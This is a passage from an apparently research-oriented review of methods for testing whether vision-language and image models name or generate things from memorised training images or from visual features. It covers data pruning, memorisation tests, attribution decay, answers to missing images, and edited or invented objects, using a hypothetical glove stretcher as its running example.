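| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ImageNet models find hard | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects from unusual angles | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newer set of ImageNet-style photographs | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet's own test photographs | 0.38 million | 68.7 | 68.6 |

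Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, about a tenth of its original level, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.4 points. The other four results changed by less than half a point, which could easily be chance. When the pruning covered all six test sets together, removing 12.4 million images, accuracy was 44.1% on sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues based their argument mostly on the accuracy that remained after the similar images were removed. The model trained without the closest matches to the sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet's own test photographs. A model trained only on ImageNet that reached this level would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, but this one scored 44.8%. For both kinds of model, the nearest training images were equally distant from the sketches, so closer matches cannot explain the additional 30 points. The researchers concluded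 that high similarity is not enough to explain CLIP's performance. They suggested, but did not test, that the size and diversity of its training data led it to learn more general features.

The small changes for ordinary photographs are less informative than the results for sketches and renditions. Pruning removed little for the photographs because LAION contained few images that were closer to those test sets than ImageNet's were. For the sketches and renditions, similar images accounted for only a small part of the accuracy.

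### Removing a whole visual style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the pruning. It removed the drawings of dogs closest to a test drawing of a dog, but left drawings of cats and other things. CLIP might have learned how drawings look from the many that remained, and combined this with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, members of the same group, closed this gap a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They set out to remove every rendition, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then used these labels to train programs to sort the rest. They set the programs strictly, so that about 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged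 there. This gave them 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two.

They then trained one CLIP model on the 57 million natural images and another on 57 million images drawn at random from LAION. On the cleaned rendition tests, the natural-image model averaged 17.8% and the random-sample model 39.6%. On the cleaned tests of natural images, the natural-image model did slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so its training had not been poor in general. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. The proportional loss of accuracy was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so they expected a similar loss with even larger training sets.

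They also ran their sorting programs on the pruned collection from the earlier study. By their strict count, at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. They say their results directly challenge the earlier study.

The second study undermines one part of the earlier conclusion, that large and diverse data had taught CLIP to recognise sketches without relying on other sketches. When CLIP was retrained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them. It kept some ability, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so training on photographs does help with drawings. The study does not contradict the other part of the conclusion, that CLIP does not need a close match for each sketch it names.

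For the glove stretcher, the nearest equivalent of a style might be the museum photograph, with its plain backdrop and even lighting. A model could rely on having trained on thousands of such photographs without relying on any particular one, and so do worse on a photograph of a stretcher in a kitchen drawer. This is a guess, since museum and kitchen photographs differ much less than photographs and sketches do.

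Neither study removed a kind of object altogether. Removing the drawings of dogs, for example, still left captioned photographs of dogs. Gideoni and colleagues removed the image-text pairs for pizza and umbrellas, which comes closer to testing what happens when a model loses all the captioned pictures of an object.

### Comparing two models trained on separate data

Retraining can also reveal whether a model has kept details of a particular image. Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, developed a test of whether a model can recover objects in a picture that the caption does not mention. A model that has learned only general patterns can guess some of these objects, because pictures captioned "breakfast", for example, often contain cups. A model that recovers many more objects than it could guess from such patterns has probably memorised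 the picture.

The test goes as follows:

1. Train two CLIP models, A and B, on separate sets of image-caption pairs that have no pair in common.
2. Take a third set of public images that neither model trained on.
3. Choose a pair from A's training data and turn its caption into an embedding with each model.
4. For each model, retrieve the public images whose embeddings are closest to that of the caption.
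5. Use an object detector to list the objects in the retrieved images, and count how many of them also appear in the original picture.

Model B shows how much the caption and general patterns reveal. If A's retrieved images contain more of the original objects than B's, this suggests that A memorised the pair.

In one example, the caption was "Healthy Fruits Have Vitamin D" and the picture showed 44 kinds of object, including oranges, carrots and blueberries. The images retrieved with model A contained 39 of the 44, compared with 10 for model B. Both models used the same caption, which names none of the fruits.

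That example is much stronger than the average. Jayaraman and colleagues plotted, for each model, the distribution of the share of recovered objects over the training images. They then measured the area between the two curves, where zero would mean no difference. On LAION data, with ImageNet as the public set, the area was 0.070 for models trained on 1 million pairs, 0.034 for 10 million and 0.012 for 50 million. The memorisation was concentrated in a small subset of the training pairs, where the gap between the models remained large.

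Suppose a museum's picture of a glove stretcher also shows a velvet-lined case and a buttonhook, but the caption says only "Glove stretcher, ivory". If model A matches the caption to pictures with cases and buttonhooks, and model B matches it to pictures of scissors, A has probably kept details of the museum's picture. But the test goes from a caption to pictures, while naming an object goes from a picture to a word. The test can therefore show that a model kept details of a picture, but not that it used them to name the object.

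Wang and colleagues object that the test considers only which objects are present, so it would miss a memorised arrangement of objects or a visual pattern, such as the engraving on a handle. They add that suitable public images may not be available. Models A and B also share no training data, so a gap between them on a single picture may come from other images in A's data, such as a second photograph of the same scene. Averages over many pictures are more reliable.

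*Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently*, a follow-up by Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, replaces model B with simpler ways to estimate what general patterns reveal. For models that take only images, the team trained a separate classifier to identify the main object from a strip of background. This lets researchers test a finished open model without retraining it. The team found that open models typically memorised less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data, which fits the decline that Jayaraman and colleagues saw as training sets grew.

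### Attribution decay in image generators

If memorisation declines with more data, a single training image might eventually have no effect. Dai and Gifford (2026) investigated this for image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. As a generator trains on more images, any one of them affects a given output less, a trend they call attribution decay.

Their measure starts with a generated picture *y*. For each training image *i*, they find the picture *y<sub>i</sub>* that the generator would have produced without that image, from the same prompt and the same random noise. The largest distance *d* between *y* and any of these alternatives is the counterfactual radius:

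$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,y_i)$$

A small radius means that removing any one training image would leave the picture almost unchanged.

Computing the effect of removing each training image would ordinarily require training a new generator for each one. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building generators from separate parts, each trained on a different selection of the images, and averaging the parts' predictions to make a picture. To remove an image, they switch off every part that trained on it. For example, four parts form six different pairs, so six images can each be assigned to a different pair. Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes the image that went to both, but the other five are still covered because each also went to part 3 or part 4. With 20 parts and ten per image, there are 184,756 possible combinations, more than the number of images in the largest collection they used.

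They trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothes, faces, artworks and other subjects. The average radius fell as the training set grew, whether they measured distance by pixels or embeddings. The same was true when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. To check that the unusual design was not responsible, they trained 1,282 ordinary generators on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and saw the same decline between 256 and 1,024 images. The most extreme cases came from an ensemble that generated digits in pure black and white. Removing any single training image left 14 of its 3,731 pictures completely unchanged. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, a 2024 preprint, also reported such pictures.

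Another of their experiments tested whether generated pictures depend on the training images most similar to them. They found the closest training image to each picture and then removed it. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one picture was a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and without Campin's works the generator produced something quite different. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged. Cases like this, in which the closest image had not been needed, became more common as the training sets grew.

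That warning also applies to recognition. The training picture closest to the glove-stretcher photograph may have had no effect on the answer. Dai and Gifford's explanation may apply too. They conjecture that the features that matter to a generator are spread redundantly over many training images, so the others make up for any one that is missing. Since this redundancy is in the data, they expect the same decay in other types of model. MIT's account of the work, *When AI art has no author* (2026), treats the question as still open for large language models.

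The conclusion that single training images rarely matter doesn't carry over so easily to recognition. Dai and Gifford measured changes in a generated picture, not whether a model named something correctly. A recognition model also starts from a photograph, which may closely match a training image, whereas a generator starts from noise. ImageNet, with more than a million training images, is larger than any collection Dai and Gifford used, yet Feldman and Zhang's influence scores show that for hundreds of test images, a correct label depended heavily on a single training image.

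Redundancy would explain both results, since most subjects, but not rare ones, have many similar pictures in the training data. Dai and Gifford expect that outputs can be traced to single images where the data are sparse, and they note that even commercial generators trained on about a billion images produce near-copies at a rate of around one in a million. A decline in the average is therefore little reassurance about a glove stretcher, which may appear in only a few training images.

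### When several images do the same work

Redundancy also makes it hard to interpret a test in which removing an image changes nothing. Suppose the training data contain two photographs of the same glove stretcher. A model names the stretcher correctly 90% of the time if it trained on at least one of them, and 10% of the time if it trained on neither. Removing only one photograph leaves accuracy at 90%, so the influence of each is zero. Removing both lowers accuracy to 10%.

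Feldman and Zhang's method catches some of this, because each of their models lacks a random 30% of the images. When one photograph is missing, the others are sometimes missing too. In a large collection, the influence score of each photograph in this example would be about:

$$0.8\times 0.3^{\,k-1}$$

| Photographs of the stretcher | Loss of accuracy when one is removed from the full data | Influence score from random subsets | Loss of accuracy when all are removed |
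|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.80 |

In every row, the model depends on this small group of pictures to the same degree. But with three photographs the score is already below Feldman and Zhang's 0.15 threshold, so their count of high-influence pairs would leave out many test images with several good matches. This may also partly explain why most of the test images they found depended on only one training image.

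The remedy is to remove images in groups. In the constructed case, a researcher could first remove all pictures of the same ivory stretcher, then those of stretchers that look much like it, and finally every picture whose caption names the tool. If the retrained model stops naming the tool after the first step, it was relying on near-duplicates. If it stops only after the last step, it was drawing on a wider range of examples, as category recognition would. If it still names the tool after all three steps, it may have connected the visible parts with text about glove stretchers in its training data, although pictures that the search missed could also explain the result.

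Missed pictures are a serious problem for large groups. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column for The Art Newspaper, Yavuz (2026) asks whether a generator could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's works. Dai answered that this was speculative, but that traces of the painting elsewhere in the data could be enough. The column gives parodies as an example. A glove stretcher also leaves traces in auction listings, scanned catalogues and photographs of dressing tables whose captions mention only the table.

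Outsiders would have to run such tests on a smaller open model as a stand-in for a leading one. Feldman and Zhang give some support for this, because they found that networks of different designs memorised largely the same CIFAR-100 images and had largely the same high-influence pairs. The overlap was greatest between networks of similar accuracy. But those networks had all trained on the same pictures, whereas an open model and a closed one may have trained on different pictures of glove stretchers, and the answer depends on those few pictures.

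## Withholding or editing the image

Retraining shows how much a model depends on its training pictures, but it requires access to the data and a lot of computing power. Withholding or editing the photograph requires only the ability to send the model a question. A tester can leave the photograph out to see whether the answer depended on it, or alter one feature to see whether the name depended on that feature.

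### Questions about missing pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images, and without telling the models that the images were missing. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, plants, paintings and licence plates. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage, meaning a confident description of a missing image.

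The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction common in such tests, to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%.

To find out how often such answers are right, Asadi and colleagues ran standard tests of visual understanding with and without the images. They define the mirage score of a model on a test as:

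$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

Without the images, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy across six tests. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the scans and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) right without images and 76.0% with them, for a mirage score of 63%. Without images, the model kept 45% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

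The scores also vary more than the average suggests. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of the questions right without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% right with them, a mirage score of only 47%. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that, for every model on every test, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The 335 comes from a later step in the paper, so the settings may have differed.

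Some of the accuracy without images comes from patterns in how people and programs write test questions. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not trained on 100,000 of the test's questions, so the result shows how predictable the questions are but is little evidence of anyone's skill at reading X-rays.

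To find questions that a model can answer without the image, test designers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with omitting the image without comment, using GPT-5.1 on three tests. Accuracy was lower on all three when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and equal in two. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. But the instruction might only have made the model more cautious, and the comparison covers only one model. Either way, a tester who tells the model to guess may underestimate how much it can answer from text.

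Their remedy, B-Clean, first runs every model under comparison without images. It then removes each question that any of them got right and compares the models, with images, on the rest. With three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions and 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

The second figure is below the 20% expected from guessing among MicroVQA's five options. The selection can explain this, because it kept only questions the model had answered wrongly from text alone, so the model fails whenever it repeats that answer. The procedure also discards many sound questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so the procedure would remove about half the questions even if their wording gave no clue to the answer. Asadi and colleagues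 therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Naming without answer options

The question "What is this?" gives the model no answer options and almost no clues. The answer could be any of thousands of object names, so a model without the photograph would almost never guess "glove stretcher".

Unlike most of the six standard tests, Phantom-0 consists of open-ended questions. When asked to identify a celestial object in a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars, GPT-4.1 named Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon. Each cited fitting details, such as a polar ice cap or prominent rings. When asked for the common name of a plant in a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro answered "fiddle-leaf fig" and described its violin-shaped leaves. Models therefore produce mirages as easily in free naming as elsewhere, but these answers are much less likely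 to be correct. The mirage scores of 70–80% can't be used to estimate how often a model would correctly name an object without seeing it.

The exception is a question that suggests the answer. "What is this Victorian tool for caring for gloves?" leaves few candidates, and so does a file called glove-stretcher.jpg. In the constructed case, the tester should send exactly the same words many times without the photograph and record how often the model answers "glove stretcher". Asadi and colleagues used this kind of repetition for another purpose, running each of five medical prompts 200 times on Gemini 3 Pro to see which diagnoses it invented. If "glove stretcher" never comes up in 200 runs, the model probably did not get the name from the wording.

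If the model failed to name the object without the image, that would rule out only an answer from text alone. Near-duplicate recall, category recognition, inference from parts and shortcuts such as relying on a pair of gloves in the background all require the photograph.

The plant example is relevant to the model's explanation in the constructed case because a model that can describe violin-shaped leaves with no picture of a plant can also describe a serrated edge that isn't in the photograph.

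### When a picture is present but unused

A model may ignore an image it receives. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response to the image mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in much the same words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model replied without the image that it couldn't answer. They also reworded each question four times. Where the rewording changed the label, they kept one response of each kind, giving them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question.

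They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On VQA-RAD, the simplest probes told the two kinds of response apart 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the wording of the responses reached 62% and 59%. So the activations carry some information about whether the model would have said the same thing without the image. Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image and reached 97% and 96%. Those scores are weaker evidence because the labels came from comparing the same two responses, and a refusal differs from an answer in many ways.

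Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model can produce a mirage in two ways, either by answering from the text and disregarding the image or by building a false image internally and answering from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as requiring the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA, a test of medical expertise. They present the two forms as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. They found no signal in the image encoder or the projector, so whatever the probes detected seems to arise in the language model.

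A simpler check for an unused picture is the shuffled-image test, in which the tester swaps pictures between questions. A model might receive a question about one patient's chest X-ray along with another patient's X-ray. It still gets an image of the usual kind, so nothing prompts it to report that the image is missing. If its answer stays the same, it probably didn't use the picture. This only holds when the two pictures have different correct answers, so a pair of patients who both have clear lungs shouldn't count. For the glove stretcher, the tester could send a photograph of a corkscrew with the original question. If the model still answered "glove stretcher", the name must have come from something other than the picture.

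### Paired edits

Swapping the whole picture changes every feature at once, so it can't show which one the model used. The paired design instead uses two edited versions of each photograph. The name the model gives should change when the edit alters a diagnostic part and stay the same when it alters something irrelevant.

For the glove stretcher, the diagnostic edit would redraw the levers so that they cross at the pivot, which turns the tool into a kind of tongs or pliers. The blades, handles and backdrop would stay the same. The irrelevant edit might add an engraved flower to one handle. The flower should cover about as many pixels as the redrawn pivot and be close to it. Otherwise, the model might respond differently to the two pictures just because one edit is more conspicuous.

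A single object gives only two outcomes, so the tester needs many objects to calculate rates. Let *n* be the number of objects that the model names correctly in the unedited photographs. The tester counts how many of these names the model gives up after the diagnostic edit, *n<sub>d</sub>*, and after the irrelevant edit, *n<sub>i</sub>*:

$$R_d=\frac{n_d}{n},\qquad R_i=\frac{n_i}{n}$$

The diagnostic change rate, *R<sub>d</sub>*, should be high, and the irrelevant change rate, *R<sub>i</sub>*, should be low. The invented figures below, for 40 correctly named tools, show why the tester needs both rates.

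| What the model's answers follow | Names changed after the diagnostic edit | Names changed after the irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall resemblance, whatever the details | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Any sign that the picture is odd | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Decoration and setting | 6 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| The diagnostic part | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

A tester who looked only at the diagnostic edit would rate the model that reacts to any oddity above the one that follows the diagnostic part. Using only the irrelevant edit, the tester would favour the model that never changes its answer. The difference between the two rates is 65 percentage points for the model that follows the diagnostic part and no more than 3 for the other two, so it separates that model from them.

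The tester has to decide what counts as a change of name before seeing any answers. A synonym shouldn't count. A change from "glove stretcher" to "hinged hand tool" probably should, because the second answer no longer names a specific object. An answer such as "a glove stretcher, although the levers seem to cross" belongs in a separate group, since it mentions the edit but keeps the name. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so the tester should send the unedited photographs several times and check how often the names change.

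A large difference between the rates is strong evidence against near-duplicate recall and against shortcuts outside the tool. But it can't distinguish between category recognition and inference from parts, since both may depend on the pivot. Graded changes to invented objects, for which the model has no learned pattern, can help distinguish the two.

### Altered logos, animals and landmarks

The largest body of results on altered pictures concerns counting. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered well-known things and asked models to count some element in each. They gave 23 kinds of bird a third leg and 68 kinds of mammal a fifth leg. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the stars or stripes on flags, removed chess pieces and added rows to game boards. They also included optical illusions and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.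 The full set had 1,392 images, counting copies at different resolutions.

The five main models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

| Altered subject | Average accuracy (%) |
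|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.12 |
| Logos | 6.13 |
| Flags | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 |

The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, so 50.87% is about what guessing would give. The other six subjects average 11.4%.

The models fail partly because they are generally weak at counting. Models trained to count, such as Molmo-72B, averaged 36.02%. But poor counting alone would produce scattered errors, and most of the wrong answers here were the familiar number.

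Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the originals and 25.11% on the altered versions. These questions still differ from free naming. A puma's extra leg isn't a diagnostic part, so it shouldn't change the animal's name. Whether a shoe with four stripes bears "the Adidas logo" depends partly on how strictly one uses the phrase. The results show that models often report how a familiar thing usually looks instead of what is in the picture. In the constructed case, a model could likewise report an uncrossed pivot because glove stretchers usually have one.

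In another experiment, Vo and colleagues used a program to cut the object out of each photograph, and they removed or redrew the surroundings in the diagrams. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the familiar version fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The background has no bearing on the number of stripes on a shoe, so removing it is much like making an irrelevant edit, yet it changed a large share of the answers. They conclude that the surroundings prompt the familiar answer. Some of the gain may have a simpler cause, since a cropped picture has less clutter and can show the stripes larger.

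In *VFaith* (2025), Yu, Zhan and colleagues edited the pictures in multiple-choice reasoning questions. Models first listed the visual cues that the correct answer depended on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a change to a cue that would make another option correct. OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-1 made the change, and people checked the results. In one picture, the Statue of Liberty replaced the statue of Christ above Rio de Janeiro, while the city and the bay stayed the same. The test has 664 pairs of original and edited images.

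To see whether models held on to their first answers, Yu and colleagues looked at the questions a model got right before the edit and wrong after it. The repeat ratio is the share of these on which the model gave its original answer again. With four options, a model that picked at random among the three wrong ones would have a ratio of about 33%.

| Model | Accuracy before editing (%) | Accuracy after editing (%) | Repeat ratio (%) |
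|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.01 | 82.81 | 86.36 |
| GPT-4o | 81.48 | 75.60 | 86.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.60 | 72.89 | 72.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.96 | 69.88 | 79.32 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.31 | 60.39 | 80.52 |

These models did far better than those in the counting test, although two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were used in both tests. Much of the difference comes from the edits. Replacing a statue is a conspicuous change that produces a picture of another familiar thing, whereas adding a fifth leg is a small change that makes a familiar thing wrong. Redrawing a glove stretcher's pivot is more like adding the fifth leg.

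The high repeat ratios suggest that many of the new errors came from models sticking to the original answer. Yu and colleagues think the models may have been trained on similar questions and pictures. Another explanation is that the models failed to detect the edit and so answered as if the picture were unchanged. The accuracy figures cover only the diagnostic edit. Without matching edits that should not change the answer, it is hard to tell how much of a six-point drop came from the changed cue and how much from the editing itself.

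### Real objects in unexpected settings

Unedited photographs avoid that problem. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and wrote 2,000 yes/no questions about whether a given object was present. Half of the questions asked about objects that were present but unexpected. To find these objects, they gave GPT-4o a list of the larger things in a photograph, asked whether each smaller thing was likely to be there too, and kept the ones it ruled out. The other half asked about absent objects that would have suited the scene, which they chose with CLIP. GPT-4o, for example, missed a train in a picture of an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

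*ORIC* tested 18 vision-language models and two object detectors. The table compares two of the models on *ORIC* and on POPE, an older test with the same kind of question. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false reports.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on *ORIC* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.75 | 75.45 |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 |

The setting did more to make GPT-4o report absent objects than to make it miss present ones. When Li and colleagues asked about objects that were present, the model recognised 85.9% of those chosen at random and 79.6% of those chosen because they were unexpected. When they asked about absent objects, it correctly denied 85.7% of those chosen at random but only 71.7% of those that suited the scene.

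Unexpected objects also tend to be small, which could make them harder to recognise in any setting. When Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size, GPT-4o still recognised the unexpected ones less often than those in POPE, at 77.5% against 82.9% for small objects and 87.4% against 94.9% for large ones.

These drops are much smaller than those for altered logos, and they come from asking about different objects instead of changing one. A tester can combine the advantages of both methods by photographing one real object in different settings, which requires no image editing. The tester could photograph the same glove stretcher on a dressing table, in a toolbox and on a bare floor, keeping the camera at the same angle and distance. If the model gives the same name each time, the name doesn't depend on the setting.

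### Objections and controls

Edited pictures can contain artefacts, such as a blurred join or a shadow that falls the wrong way. A model might drop the name "glove stretcher" because the redrawn pivot looks smudged, which would inflate the diagnostic change rate. The irrelevant edit partly controls for this if the same program makes both edits. A sham edit, in which the program redraws the pivot exactly as it was, is a closer control because the new picture has the artefacts without the crossed levers. Better still, a metalworker could make a copy with crossed levers, and the tester could photograph both tools.

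Artefacts are a less convincing explanation when a model keeps its answer, since an odd-looking picture should make it less confident in the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues inspected all the generated images by hand and rejected poor or debatable ones. They also drew the flags and game boards with code, which leaves no generator artefacts, and accuracy was still only 9.25% on flags and 2.26% on game boards. Manual inspection is necessary because image generators also tend to produce the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often produced the usual four. A tester who asks for a glove stretcher with crossed levers may likewise get a picture of an ordinary one, and the model would then be right to keep the name.

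The model may also fail to see a small change, in which case an unchanged name reveals little about how the model reached it. Yu and colleagues tested for this with 91 questions in which models had to choose the correct description of an edited cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41.76% right, GPT-4o 36.26% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 25.27%, so these models apparently missed many of the edits. In the counting test, accuracy was 17.57% for logos on shoes and 0.44% for the smaller logos on cars, which also suggests that size affects accuracy.

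As one control, Vo and colleagues showed each picture at three resolutions, which made little difference. As another, they trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The information about the extra leg had therefore reached the encoder's output, and the failure came later. But a classifier trained to count legs may use details that the language model has never learned to use.

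For the glove stretcher, the tester can enlarge the pivot and ask, in a separate conversation, "Do the two levers cross?" The tester should not ask this before asking for the name, because the question would draw attention to the pivot. If the model answers correctly for both versions of the photograph but calls both tools glove stretchers, it can detect the pivot but doesn't use it to name the tool. If it can't tell the versions apart, the tester should discard that pair of edits.

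People overlook changes to familiar things too, so a model's mistake need not mean that it works differently from a person. Vo and colleagues gave their questions to people under a time limit, and accuracy ranged from about 45% to about 96%, well above the models' average of 17.05%. Showing people the edited pictures also helps check whether the edits are fair. For a glove stretcher, those people would need to know the tool or have its action explained, because someone who has never heard of it can't judge whether the name should change. If informed people miss the crossed levers at a glance but notice them when they take their time, a model that misses them may be relying on the same quick recognition. It would still not have inferred the name from the pivot.

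Extra time has limited benefits for models. Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, accuracy in the counting test rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Telling models to double-check the answer or rely only on the image helped only slightly. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging the picture, it used them on 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by less than two points.

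GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models Vo and colleagues tested, showed similar biases. Grok-4 averaged 17.71%, close to the five main models. Both models have since had successors, so a tester should measure the two change rates again for the model being tested.

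## Testing on objects the model cannot have seen

An edited photograph may still be based on a picture in the training data. A tester can rule this out by using an object that did not exist when the developer collected that data.

One way to test a model on an object it cannot have seen is to have a craftsman make a glove stretcher to a new design. The model can still name it correctly if it learned the general pattern of glove stretchers from museum photographs. The other way is to invent a new kind of object. This also rules out recognising the category of the object as a whole, since the model has had no examples to learn from. Once someone publishes pictures of either object, later models may train on them.

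### Questions for an object without a name

An invented object has no name to recall, so "What is this?" has no right answer. Instead, testers can show the object with a made-up word, such as "dax", and see whether the model matches the word to the object. They can then ask whether the word also fits altered versions of the object or new examples of it. Or they can ask what the object could be used for.

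The question about use comes closest to testing inference from parts, but a new object may have a familiar use. A model can recognise the edge of a knife even if the knife's design is strange. *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types* (2026) therefore withholds whole types of use, such as cutting, from training. The model must then mark the region of a picture that serves the withheld use. The best existing model did not do this reliably.

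Questions about a made-up word, such as "dax", have a different weakness. The tester has to show the model an example of a dax, so the prompt contains the kind of near-duplicate that the tester kept out of the training data. The model can then answer by comparing the two pictures.

### How far a made-up word stretches

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 90 objects and animals. Thirty were familiar things, such as a chair renamed "blomwich". Thirty were combinations, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, or a lion with the texture of bird feathers. Only the other 30 were fully invented. For these, the researchers combined written specifications for the outline, material, structure, surface and colours, and a Google image generator drew the result. One specification described a coral-coloured ceramic dome on splayed, tapering legs.

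They then changed each picture in 11 ways. Five were simple alterations such as noise, pixelation and a shift in colour. The other six changed the texture, background, artistic style or shape, or added or removed parts. They applied each change at up to 20 levels, each starting from the result of the one before, which produced 19,176 images in all. The generator did not always follow instructions, and when the researchers checked 100 pairs of neighbouring levels by eye, they found 18 faulty.

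The researchers tested five models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models. In one test, a model was given the original object with its made-up word, four similar-looking pictures with ordinary captions, and finally a changed version of the object, whose caption it had to complete. For the open models, the researchers also measured the probability of the made-up word. In a third test, the models were given only the original and the changed version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the made-up word could apply to both.

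Thirty people answered the same rating question about 800 pairs of pictures, with three ratings for each pair. No fact settles whether a dax that has lost two legs is still a dax, so the human ratings serve as the standard.

Ratings from people and models largely changed in the same way. Both fell most when parts were added or removed or the shape was deformed, and much less when the colour or texture changed. The table shows how closely each model's average ratings followed people's. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

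| Model | All changes | Removed parts only | New backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Molmo-2 8B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Idefics-3 8B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The first column overstates the agreement. It compares averages for 56 combinations of change and level, so a model scores well if it merely treats a missing part as more serious than a new colour. The other columns each use only eight averages, so they are unreliable, especially for backgrounds, where the ratings barely change.

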